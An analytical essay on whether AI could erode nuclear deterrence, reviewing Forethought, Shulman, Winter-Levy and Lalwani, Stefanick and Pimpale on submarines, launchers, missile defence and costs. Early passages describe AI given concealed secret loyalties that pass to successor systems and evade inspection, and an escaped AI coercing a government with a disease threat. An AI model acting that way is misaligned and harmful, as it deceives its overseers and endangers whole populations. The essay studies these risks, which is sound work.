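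In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could seize power in their own country. They describe three dangers:

- A president or general could insist that military AI obey them personally.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that they conceal until the coup. The head of an AI company might put it into one generation of AI, which would then pass it on to the systems it helped design.
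- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup, hack military systems or build their own weapons.

Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their behaviour until they receive a particular signal. Inspectors would find a secret loyalty especially hard to detect if their own AI was much weaker than the one they were inspecting. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. An AI company only a few months ahead could therefore build systems that outsiders were unable to check. A coup might not require control of the whole military, because in the past a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

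These arguments are about domestic coups, and a foreign government would face extra obstacles. A president can order the army to buy a particular AI system, but China is unlikely to buy American software to run its missile forces. Forethought suggests that foreign adversaries might insert secret loyalties into AI models, and that a leading AI project with powerful hacking abilities might be able to insert them into its competitors' models. The foreign government would have to do this undetected, then wait until its rival had put those models in charge of enough of its forces.

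A foreign-backed coup would need control of the nuclear weapons as well as the capital. Someone who seizes power at home can keep the arsenal, but a foreign sponsor has to make sure that neither its new ally nor officers loyal to the old government will use it. The ally might keep the weapons as insurance against the sponsor. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* avoids the hardest of these obstacles because the Chinese AI is already disloyal to its government.

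The Spanish conquest of Mexico may be a better analogy for this route than for defeating a nuclear arsenal. Shulman told Patel that the Spaniards' local allies, who made up most of their army, ended up subjugated too. A faction offered foreign help with a coup would have good reason to fear the same outcome.

### Demands too small for a nuclear war

Shulman's escaped AI might begin by threatening a country with a deadly disease and asking only to be left alone while it built more robots, rather than demanding surrender. The government would have to choose between disaster now and a promise of good treatment that might be false. Once the AI had the robots, the government would be less able to refuse its next demand.

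A state with a large lead in AI could press a rival one demand at a time, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. It might first demand a trade concession, then a disputed island, then limits on the rival's AI research. Like Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of these might fall short of what the other side would fight a nuclear war over. The rival would then never have a good time to use its arsenal, even though the weapons still worked.

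The state making the demands risks war because it does not know where the rival's threshold is. Suppose each demand takes 1 percent of whatever the rival still has and carries a 1 percent chance of nuclear war. After 50 demands, the rival would have lost about 40 percent of what it started with, and the chance that war had broken out would also be about 40 percent. AI could reduce this risk if it predicted the rival's reactions accurately enough for the state to avoid the riskiest demands. But those reactions depend on things like a leader's pride and fear of losing office, and the rival can change how it will react by announcing that it will fight over the next demand, however small.

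A country is also more likely to make concessions if it believes they will be the last. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman explained why a country that was behind in AI would struggle to judge this. It could not easily tell whether the leader's AI was giving honest advice about a deal, and the leader would not want to hand over the model for inspection, since the model was the source of its bargaining power. He suggested that the weaker country's AI could cross-examine the leader's AI, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it. If this worked, it would help the two countries reach a fair agreement and make false promises less useful to a country that planned to keep asking for more.

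### How a rival could protect the decision

Shulman expects the governments of countries such as the United States and China to have AI advisers too, built or checked by their own allies. Such an adviser could point out false claims that people miss, whereas the participants in the persuasion experiments had no such help.

This protection depends on the adviser being loyal. Shulman doubts that Russia or China could find every deliberate flaw in a large commercial program such as Windows, and AI models can also contain hidden triggers. Seeing the source code would help but not be enough. A country could reduce the risk by using several independent AI systems to check each other, as Forethought recommends for military AI, but systems built from the same original model might share the same secret loyalty.

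Two of Goldstein and Salib's suggestions, sharing launch authority and automating retaliation, would also help against persuasion. If ten commanders can each launch independently, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of persuading each one not to, the chance that all ten hold fire is only 35 percent. An automatic system cannot be talked out of firing, but an attacker may be able to subvert it if it relies on complicated software. A very simple device would be harder to interfere with.

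An attempt at persuasion or subversion could start the war it was meant to avoid. A government that discovered foreign interference with its leaders or launch systems might reasonably conclude that a first strike was coming. It would not know how many other people or systems the attacker had reached, so it might put its forces on alert, or launch an attack while it still trusted those forces. Failing to persuade even one general could leave the attacker worse off than if it had never tried.

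## Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case that deterrence holds, and the views of nuclear specialists

An attacker wouldn't need to persuade anyone to hold fire if AI could destroy the other side's missiles, block the launch order or intercept the missiles after launch. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think AI probably couldn't do any of these reliably enough. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, their 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, makes this case, and the Bulgarian news site Fakti reposted it as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*. They gave more detail in a March 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*.

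Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, among others, thought superintelligence might leave rivals at the mercy of the leading country. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that AI will not let one country dictate to another that can still retaliate. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but still cannot make it do things it strongly opposes.

Winter-Levy studies AI and national security, and Lalwani is a lawyer who was a White House director for technology and national security. Neither is a career nuclear specialist, and for technical details they rely on people who have worked much longer on submarines, missile defence or command systems. Those specialists disagree, and few have written about superintelligence.

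### Finding submarines

The AI methods for finding submarines that are closest to what navies do now would combine faint signals from thousands of sensors. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy mentioned sonar, detectors for the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar that might pick up a wake on the surface. He doubted that this would be enough. The sensors would have to cover tens of millions of square miles of noisy water, including areas where the enemy could sabotage them. The submarine's owner could also jam them or play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time, because even one could carry a large arsenal. Winter-Levy puts the maximum at 200 warheads, about twice the usual American load.

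He recommended *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) by Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985 and wrote a book about hunting missile submarines. Stefanick concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines will probably remain reliable for retaliation "over the next 20 years and beyond".

Submarines hunt each other mainly by listening. Listening reveals the direction of a sound but not its distance, and it works over shorter ranges as submarines get quieter. In 2009 a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic. A hunter can instead send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but the target can generally hear the pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the target.

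Stefanick works through an American search for five Russian or Chinese submarines, using assumptions that favour the hunters. Each target stays in its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres, and the Americans know the boundaries. Two attack submarines search each zone at 10 kilometres an hour. They detect anything within 10 kilometres, never raise a false alarm and meet no resistance. They would need about 63 days to sweep the zone once, which would be enough if the target stayed still. But a moving target can slip into water that the hunters have already checked, so the chance of having found it after t days is

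**1 − e^(−t/T)**

where T is the 63 days needed for one sweep. The hunters need about six months for a 95 percent chance of finding any one submarine. Even then, the chance that they have found all five is only 77 percent. After 60 days it is about 10 percent.

By the same formula, an attacker would need about 290 times the search capacity to have a 95 percent chance of finding all five within a day. That could mean 2,900 hunters instead of 10, or 290 hunters that could each detect a submarine from 100 kilometres away. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, but Shulman and Aschenbrenner imagine factories that could make far more than 2,900 drones.

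More drones would not automatically solve the problem of false alarms. A search system may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint sound is a submarine. If it makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine one time in a million, it will report about 24 nonexistent submarines a day. Lowering its sensitivity would reduce false alarms but make it miss more real submarines. A string of false alarms can also look just like the track of a moving submarine. Stefanick says that with too many false alarms, a tracking system can fail even if it has unlimited computing power.

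This part of his argument applies most directly to superintelligence, because an AI cannot recover information its sensors never collected. But it might design sensors that collect more, or find the submarine another way, such as by hacking the records of the country that owns it.

Stefanick also considers drones that follow an American submarine through 10 million square kilometres of ocean. When one drone runs low on power, another must take over. If each can signal quietly over 10 kilometres, the attacker needs one roughly every 10 kilometres, or about 100,000 in total, plus many more in transit or under repair. He calls this impractical. A 10-kilometre signal would probably give the drone away, and with a range of one kilometre the attacker would need 10 million drones. These numbers would be less of an obstacle in the automated economy that Binder describes. In *An AI Capabilities Gap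 Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the barriers are cost rather than physics.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines near home, in areas called bastions that they can guard with aircraft, mines and seabed sensors. An American hunter that enters a bastion is itself a target. If the defender's sensors come across hunters at three times the rate that hunters come across submarines, the defender has a 75 percent chance of making the first detection. A submarine can also lead its pursuer past hidden sensors. Stefanick expects neural networks to help the defender more than the hunter, because the defender can collect data continuously in its own waters.

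He also assumes that the two sides' sensors and data processing will improve in parallel. That assumption would fail if only one state had superintelligence. In OpenAI's scenario, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so 20 years of progress would take two, and his forecast could become outdated much sooner than he expects.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, supports Stefanick's main conclusion. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI for processing sonar sounds offered a real improvement, and an incremental one. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) are much more pessimistic in *Transparent Oceans?*, warning in the subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". John Shanahan, a retired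 American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

### Finding missile trucks

Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to photograph than submarines, and AI is already good at recognising objects in photographs. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI would have plenty of pictures to learn from. Countries with these launchers can respond by covering roads with nets, building decoys and using their radios less. In a crisis they could also shoot down satellites and move the launchers unobserved. Most of these measures are simple enough for a country that is far behind in AI.

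A mobile launcher can move after an attacker locates it. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, describe a RAND model of an attack on a launcher whose position the attacker knows at the moment of firing. The missile takes ten minutes to arrive, and covering everywhere the launcher could have gone by then takes three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones. Destroying 100 launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 of the 1,770 warheads that the United States deploys. If each launcher had ten convincing decoys, it would take at least 3,300.

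The area grows with the square of the truck's speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it, which is why Winter-Levy lists faster driving as a countermeasure. But the area also grows with the square of the weapon's flight time, so an attacker can shrink it by firing from closer. In the RAND model, one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby are enough, and non-nuclear weapons might work if they could arrive within a few minutes. The tiny drones that Shulman and Aschenbrenner imagine would be even closer.

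Geist and Lohn thought a country surrounded by such weapons might fire its missiles before it lost them. They suggested an agreement, with inspections, to keep the weapons a certain distance away. It would be much harder to verify that nobody had already smuggled in a million drones.

In the late 1980s, a US research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bomber crews to attack Soviet missile trucks.

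The RAND study drew on three workshops in 2017. In one of them the usual roles were reversed, with a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluding that AI could track and target mobile launchers, and a group that included a leading AI researcher disagreeing. The researcher worked on generating realistic fake data, and the group thought machine learning was inherently easy to fool, so countries would be able to hide their launchers from it.

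Some nuclear specialists were worried before AI became central to the discussion. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that accurate weapons had undermined hardening and better remote sensing had undermined concealment. They still considered mobile missiles a major challenge, but noted how much American sensors had improved since 1991, when the coalition struggled to find Iraq's launchers. Their argument does not depend on superintelligence, or even on advanced AI.

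Russia seems to have taken threats of this kind seriously. Geist and Lohn report that it had planned to scrap its large silo missiles and rely on truck-mounted ones, but then developed a new large silo missile, Sarmat. They think fears about the trucks' vulnerability contributed to the change. Russia would probably have to launch Sarmat during an attack rather than after it, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

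### Missile defence

Winter-Levy says most experts think missile attackers have a large advantage over defenders, who have to hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. He cites discussions of an American defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might be able to stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not Russia's.

Decoys are a large part of the problem because they usually cost much less than interceptors. If 30 missiles survive a first strike, and each carries one warhead and nine decoys that the defence cannot distinguish from it, firing two interceptors at every object would take 600. AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but it would need good data about them. A rival can keep that data secret, or change how its missiles behave during tests to mislead observers.

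Shulman's thousands of interceptors per missile could shoot at every decoy in this example, so the cost argument is strong only if interceptors stay expensive compared with decoys. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that a defence on that scale would take years to build and rivals would respond before it was ready.

Russia is already working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would go underneath such a shield and could cross an ocean to destroy a coastal city. Geist and Lohn, who call it by its earlier name, Status-6, see it as a response to American missile defences and Russian fears of a first strike. It has to steer itself because communicating underwater is difficult, so advances in AI helped make it possible.

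### Command systems and retaliation without an order

Better intelligence would not help much against the deepest command bunkers, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to be more useful for tracking mobile and airborne command posts, attacking early-warning satellites and breaking into computer networks.

Winter-Levy finds cyberattack the most plausible route, but it is also the hardest to assess. The networks almost certainly have vulnerabilities, and governments may add more as they replace analogue equipment with digital systems. But an intruder would have to keep its access undetected until the day of the strike. Nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

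Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and they open the prime minister's letter if they decide it has. Losing contact with London could contribute to a decision to retaliate, so an attacker could not rely on cutting communications alone to prevent it.

The Soviet Perimeter system was probably less automatic than its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders seem to have considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. They chose one that would have passed launch authority to commanders in the field, who would still have had to decide whether to launch. An attacker who had killed the leadership would therefore still have to find, stop or persuade those commanders. Russian media say Perimeter still exists and uses some kind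 of AI.

Sharing launch authority makes an accidental war more likely, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledged. Suppose 50 crews can launch without further orders, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of doing so by mistake or against its government's wishes. The chance of at least one such launch is about 0.5 percent a year, or 5 percent over a decade. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially worried about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

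*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* examines how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take when they add AI to nuclear systems. A government may take these risks because it overestimates a rival's AI. Countries that trust their second strike have less reason to automate parts of it in dangerous ways.

Many arms control specialists worry more about this problem than about a disarming strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that keeping a human "in the loop" is necessary but not enough, because nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what the phrase means or how to enforce it.

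### A strike that cannot be rehearsed

Fearon argued that nobody could practise all the steps of a first strike together. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that even testing some of them on the real target could start a war. Malware running inside a rival's launch network would look like the beginning of an attack. The attacker would have to use a simulation instead, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the rival's best-kept secrets.

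An engineer would need about 300 successful trials in a row to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than 1 percent of the time, but the attacker would have no trials of the complete strike.

A superintelligence might reduce this problem by stealing the plans of the rival's systems and building much better simulations. It could not eliminate the problem, because the rival might have planted false plans or since changed its procedures.

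### Temporary windows and a fast takeoff

Winter-Levy accepts that one country may become vulnerable for a while. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, because they were noisy and many had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet whom Stefanick quotes, recalled that the navy could "know exactly where they were", in port or at sea.

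Winter-Levy says this advantage was never enough for a splendid first strike, which would also have had to destroy the Soviet forces on land. But the advantage lasted for years because the Soviets were slow to respond, which is a reason for caution about his argument that rivals will adapt. He thinks, however, that a major nuclear power would make adapting a top priority.

A very fast AI takeoff worries him more. He compares how quickly AI gives a country a military advantage with how quickly its rivals can protect themselves. If the advantage arrives first, the rivals are vulnerable for a time. Lalwani says this scenario "could really change the calculus", and they want governments to take it seriously even if they think it is unlikely.

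The most dangerous change might be an AI becoming much better at interpreting data that American satellites and submarines already collected. A rival would notice if the United States covered the seabed with sensors or built an enormous missile defence, but it might not notice this change, and so would have no obvious reason to move its trucks or change its procedures. Such a breakthrough would require less construction than Shulman's build-up, though the AI could find only what existing sensors had recorded.

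Winter-Levy expects some obstacles to remain even then. Armed forces take time to test new technology, rewrite their plans and persuade leaders to rely on it. He says nobody can know how long this would take. A government might speed up the process by giving more of the work to AI, but would then rely on AI to check whether the attack would succeed.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly set aside inventions that nobody can anticipate. That approach is reasonable for judging a specific proposal, but it leaves Bostrom's argument largely unanswered. They insist that a superintelligence must obey physics and that political success requires more than superior technology. Their example is Afghanistan, where the United States lost to the Taliban after two decades despite an overwhelming technological advantage.

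### Where the specialists disagree

These forecasts are about different kinds of AI, so they conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Source | Technology considered | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lieber and Press, 2017 | Accurate weapons and better sensors | Arsenals have become easier to destroy |
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | Mainly AI short of superintelligence, up to 2040 | AI could upset nuclear stability even if it works imperfectly |
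| Stefanick, 2025 | New sensors, drones and neural networks | Submarines should stay reliable for at least 20 years |
| Sanchez, 2026 | New sensors and AI for sonar | A threat to submarines is highly unlikely for decades |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025–26 | Mostly gradual progress, with a fast takeoff as a possible exception | Deterrence will probably hold |

Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because they thought it would either save humanity or destroy it, and that nuclear strategy would matter little either way. They did not examine a superintelligence that obeys one government and helps it defeat another, which is the possibility later writers find most important.

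Some workshop participants believed that countries could protect themselves by fooling an enemy's AI, which is one of the best arguments for deterrence. But Geist and Lohn's summary of that group's views weakens the argument by making an exception for superintelligence, which it describes as resistant to such tricks. Nets, decoys and false signals might therefore work well against the AI these specialists had in mind but much less well against the superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes.

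Geist has since put more emphasis on deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who list a "fog of war machine" among the weapons that could overturn the nuclear balance. Geist thinks such a machine could preserve the balance by making the defender's forces harder to find. Winter-Levy says Geist has also argued that some of the problems in a first strike may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy doesn't know if he himself would go that far.

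Lieber and Press dissent most clearly from the view that arsenals are secure. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, their 2006 warning about an American first strike covered China as well as Russia. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that 17 years later they repeated their warnings about the end of mutual assured destruction. The absence of such a strike is weak evidence against them, since a president could have many reasons not to attempt one.

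Specialists also disagree about whether a strike has to be nearly perfect to be useful. Winter-Levy says most academics think it does. They regard the ability to destroy 90 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal as useless and dangerous, because 60 warheads would be left. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, think there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They also argue that a country able to limit its losses can make more convincing threats.

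If they are right, AI could change relations between nuclear powers well before it made a splendid first strike possible. Geist and Lohn similarly argue that a tracking system is destabilising if a rival merely believes it works, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. A leader might trust such a system and launch an attack that fails, or a rival might fire first out of fear of it.

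## Pimpale's argument from falling costs (2026)

An attacker with enough satellites, drones and interceptors could overcome many of the obstacles that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe, but no country has been able to afford that many. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that AI could change this. He thinks a country well ahead in AI could make military hardware so cheaply that disarming a nuclear rival would become realistic, while the rival would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

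Pimpale's argument requires less of AI than Shulman's or Aschenbrenner's, since it does not depend on superintelligence or on robots that build more robots. In a longer technical essay, he assumes AI that does almost all routine office work and most programming, and that helps engineers design hardware. He relies on known technologies because he expects AI to reach those first. His precedent is H. G. Wells, who imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. Because the technologies are known, critics can check his proposals one by one, which they cannot do with Bostrom's unknown inventions.

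### Six requirements for a disarming strike

Pimpale says an attacker would have to meet six requirements at the same time.

| Requirement | Why it has been hard | What he thinks AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | The victim can fire before the attack lands | AI might find software flaws that delay or confuse the warning |
| Find and destroy submarines | They hide in a very large area | Cheaper satellites and underwater drones, and better signal processing |
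| Find and destroy mobile launchers | They move and hide once dispersed | Somewhat faster manufacturing and image analysis |
| Destroy all silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More accurate guidance |
| Stop the surviving missiles | Interceptors are few and expensive | Much cheaper interceptors, on the ground and in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill millions | Accuracy that allows much smaller warheads |

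Pimpale argues that these requirements have protected arsenals because meeting them was "prohibitively expensive", not physically impossible. This is most convincing for missile defence, since engineers have had most of the components since the 1980s. It also fits mobile launchers, because he thinks a country could already build satellites to track them continuously without any advantage in AI. The United States plans to start launching its own in 2028.

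Falling costs matter less for finding submarines, because several detection methods have physical limits, as Pimpale acknowledges. They matter even less for the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He cites a 1986 study estimating that fallout from an attack on American silos would kill between 2.2 million and 14.9 million people. He thinks smaller warheads could reduce the deaths to tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of deaths in wars that countries are willing to start. But a president might refuse to be the first to use nuclear weapons since 1945 however few deaths were expected, and would also have to consider what would happen if the strike failed.

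### Who could attempt it, and when

Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and produce by the mid-2030s. A country with a large enough lead would then need another two to five years to prepare. He allows two to four years for the system that finds submarines and three to five for missile defence.

Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could try. Both have advanced AI industries, large defence budgets and nuclear arsenals. Russia has no significant AI industry, so he treats it only as a possible victim. He does not know which country will lead. He put the United States about seven months ahead when he wrote, but thinks a longer race would favour China because of its greater industrial capacity.

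AI has since improved at software faster than he assumed. He expected it to complete tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Design work may therefore become cheap sooner than he predicted. The two to five years of preparation would shorten less, because they depend largely on production lines and rocket launches.

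Disarming a country is harder if it has nuclear-armed allies. If China attacked the United States, Britain and France might retaliate, so China might have to disarm all three at once. Pimpale mentions this but mostly leaves the smaller nuclear powers out of his analysis. Britain and France have missile submarines, which China would also have to find.

### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, most bombers are parked, and many submarines are in port. The attacker would know where all of these were. It would still have to find the few submarines at sea and destroy everything else before the victim's leaders could assess the warning and order a launch. In a crisis, the launchers would disperse and more submarines would sail.

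The plan also relies on missile defence to stop whatever the first strike misses, and Pimpale admits that nobody could build such a defence secretly. He imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A rival that saw them going up would have years to put more submarines to sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons. By the time the defence was ready, the attacker would have lost the easy targets that made a surprise attack attractive.

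Pimpale's own example suggests that a rival would not see an attacker's interceptors as purely defensive. China protested strongly when the United States deployed THAAD in South Korea, even though that system was tiny by comparison and had an obvious use against North Korea.

The leader could instead reveal its new weapons and hope that the rival would give in without a war. Pimpale thinks this could avoid any deaths and would be less vulnerable to spies. But the rival would then know what it had to counter. He expects the leader, with its better AI, to respond to each countermeasure faster than the rival could devise the next.

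### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale expresses the contest as a cost-exchange ratio, the cost of neutralizing a weapon divided by the cost of fielding it. (Some references, including Surf Wiki's *Cost-exchange ratio*, put the attacker's cost on top, so that a high number favours the defence.)

The idea comes from the American debate over missile defence in the 1960s. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, asked Kent to compare every means of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack, including missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. The resulting study, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), examined how both superpowers might spend their money and found the ratio unfavourable to the defence.

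By 1967, people were already distinguishing between whether missile defence was possible and whether it was affordable. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) described deployment as "very feasible" as a result of research, then discussed its cost. The Johnson administration scaled its plans down that year to a thin defence against China or a limited Soviet attack. A later version that protected missile silos became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to stop funding it the same year.

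Suppose an interceptor costs $20 million and the warhead or decoy it has to stop costs $5 million. If one interceptor is enough, the cost ratio is 4 to 1 against the defence. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $2 million and the rival's costs stay the same, the ratio falls to 0.4 to 1, in the defence's favour. If the rival's costs also fall tenfold, to $500,000, the ratio stays at 4 to 1.

More generally, if the leader's costs fall by a factor of a and the rival's by a factor of b, then

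**new ratio = old ratio × (b / a)**

In this example, the leader's costs must fall by a factor more than four times the rival's before defence becomes cheaper. At the 55 percent hit rate of current American interceptors, the defence needs four independent shots for a 96 percent chance of stopping one object. The starting cost ratio is then 16 to 1, and if only the leader's costs fall tenfold, it is still 1.6 to 1.

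A ratio below one would not guarantee that the defence stopped every warhead, and a much richer country could still afford defence at a ratio above one. The United States could in principle outspend Russia even at 4 to 1, but would have much more trouble outspending China.

### How long the lead would have to last

The formula depends on the difference between the two countries' costs, so Pimpale's argument needs a lasting gap in AI. Suppose costs fall tenfold over five years at a steady rate, and the rival follows the same path after a delay. With one interceptor per object and a starting ratio of 4 to 1, the ratio while both countries' costs are falling would be:

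| Rival's delay | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.1 to 1 |
| 1 year | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 years | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 years | 1.0 to 1 |

The leader would need a lead of about three years to break even. Once its costs stopped falling, the ratio would climb back to 4 to 1 as the rival caught up. A faster fall in costs would make a short lead more valuable. If costs fell tenfold in a year, a seven-month lead would be enough to break even.

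In an earlier post, Pimpale argued that current AI methods point to a slow takeoff lasting months to years, in which no project is likely to get far ahead. That counts against a three-year lead. In the technical essay, he says the gap might grow anyway, because governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies and because a country with better AI can use it to improve its AI faster.

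The gap is likely to be larger with Russia. Pimpale expects Russia to avoid relying on another country's commercial AI for military work and to use open models several years behind the best. His cost argument therefore applies more strongly to Russia than to China, but Russia has far more warheads to destroy or intercept.

### Would costs fall tenfold?

Supporters of missile defence have predicted a reversal of the ratio before. During the Reagan administration, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that cheaper computers, sensors and launches were already shifting the advantage to the defence. Computers have become much cheaper since then, but American defences against long-range missiles are still very small. This history shows that cheaper components are not enough by themselves, but it does not refute Pimpale, because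 the end of the Cold War also reduced the demand for a large system.

Pimpale's main evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the cost of what they sell, including materials, technicians and manufacturing engineers. If AI eliminated research, development, sales and administration costs, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, the cost of what the companies sell would also have to shrink by roughly two thirds to four fifths.

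He thinks much of that category could shrink too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers development and testing, spread over few sales. But a buyer could reduce that share by ordering thousands, even without better AI, so a rival could get part of the saving too.

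Pimpale also estimates that AI could help cut the price of an American long-range interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could probably make it without AI for about $17.5 million, a quarter of the current price. AI would then account for only the remaining sixfold reduction, rather than the whole 23-fold fall.

Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and he does not expect this to fall much. With the silo included, the cost per interceptor drops from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. He suggests housing interceptors in groups. If ten could share one $21 million silo, each would cost about $5 million.

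Pimpale estimates that 100,000 orbital interceptors would cost $10 billion to build and $10 billion to launch. The launch estimate assumes a price of $100 per kilogram. At the current price of about $1,600 per kilogram, launching them would cost $160 billion. Much of the saving therefore depends on cheaper rockets, which a rival might also develop.

Orbiting interceptors are also badly suited to stopping several missiles fired from one place, because only the interceptors passing nearby can reach them. Pimpale uses a rough figure of 10,000 interceptors per missile, so stopping ten missiles from one submarine would take 100,000. Even at his low prices, the interceptors needed for each additional missile would cost $2 billion. If the missile cost $100 million, the defender would have to spend 20 times as much as the attacker.

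Pimpale calls this by far the most serious problem with the system, but thinks a superpower could afford enough interceptors to deal with one missed submarine. Ground-based interceptors could try to stop missiles that got past those in orbit. The rival could respond by keeping several submarines close together, although that would make them easier to find.

### What the rival could do in time

The nets and decoys that Winter-Levy suggested for hiding mobile launchers are cheap, and Pimpale thinks they would take weeks or months, much less time than the attacker would need to build the rest of its system. The rival would be exposed mainly if it did not know that its launchers had become easy to track, so he thinks an attacker would gain most from secretly developing the ability to track them.

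Later rounds would cost the rival more. Better sensors might detect exhaust through the nets, forcing the rival to build sealed, ventilated tunnels or redesign the launchers to run on electricity. The result would resemble the expensive shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. Many launchers might survive, but the rival would have lost the cheap, flexible force it started with.

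Pimpale thinks new submarines would probably arrive too late, because they would take five to seven years to enter service even if AI did nearly all the design work. The rival could build more missiles sooner, but if its costs stayed high, the leader could eventually afford to neutralize each new missile.

As a last resort, the rival could threaten to set off bombs on its own territory that are designed to produce heavy fallout. Goldstein and Salib suggested a similar threat based on nuclear winter. Pimpale thinks that most of the fallout would land near the explosions, but that the threat could still deter an attack if enough of the bombs were likely to go off. But the bombs would be in fixed places, so the attacker could try to destroy them along with the silos.

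The rival could also sabotage the leader's AI development, but only early on. Once the leader had trained its models, it could run them fairly cheaply, and destroying some data centres would not eliminate the weapons those models had helped design.

Pimpale prefers a treaty, although he expects the terms to be painful for the weaker country. The leader would bargain based on the strength it expected to have later, and the weaker country would worry that the leader might break its promises. He suggests that the leader put up collateral, such as recent missile designs or an AI model, which the other country would receive if the leader cheated. This would help only if somebody could detect the cheating and the leader could not stop the handover.

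### Obstacles that money does not remove

AI can speed up a project only so much if people still have to run experiments. If experiments take 20 percent of the time and AI reduces everything else to nothing, the project goes only five times faster. Pimpale recognises this limit and considers mass production the largest technical uncertainty. Factory workers learn much of what they know by practice and never write it down, so AI may struggle to learn it. Without that knowledge, a factory may be unable to produce a cheap design reliably.

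A disarming strike would require a great many people and systems to act together without a leak. Pimpale accepts that a clean strike might never become fully reliable, and he gives no probability that it will. He argues that AI could make the necessary systems practical before defenders adapt, not that it breaks deterrence directly.

Readers of AI Frontiers posted three short replies. One called the article "obviously incorrect" without explaining why. Another objected that the strikes could not reach silos under hundreds of metres of rock or soil. Missiles buried that deep would be very hard to destroy, but their owner would need a way to get them to the surface after an attack, and the attacker could try to block the exits.

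The remaining reader thought that merely expecting a disarming strike to become possible could be dangerous, because governments that expected it would rely more on launch on warning. Geist and Lohn had a similar concern about tracking systems, and Pimpale makes the same point as the reader at the end of his article. If they are right, the danger could begin well before the mid-2030s.

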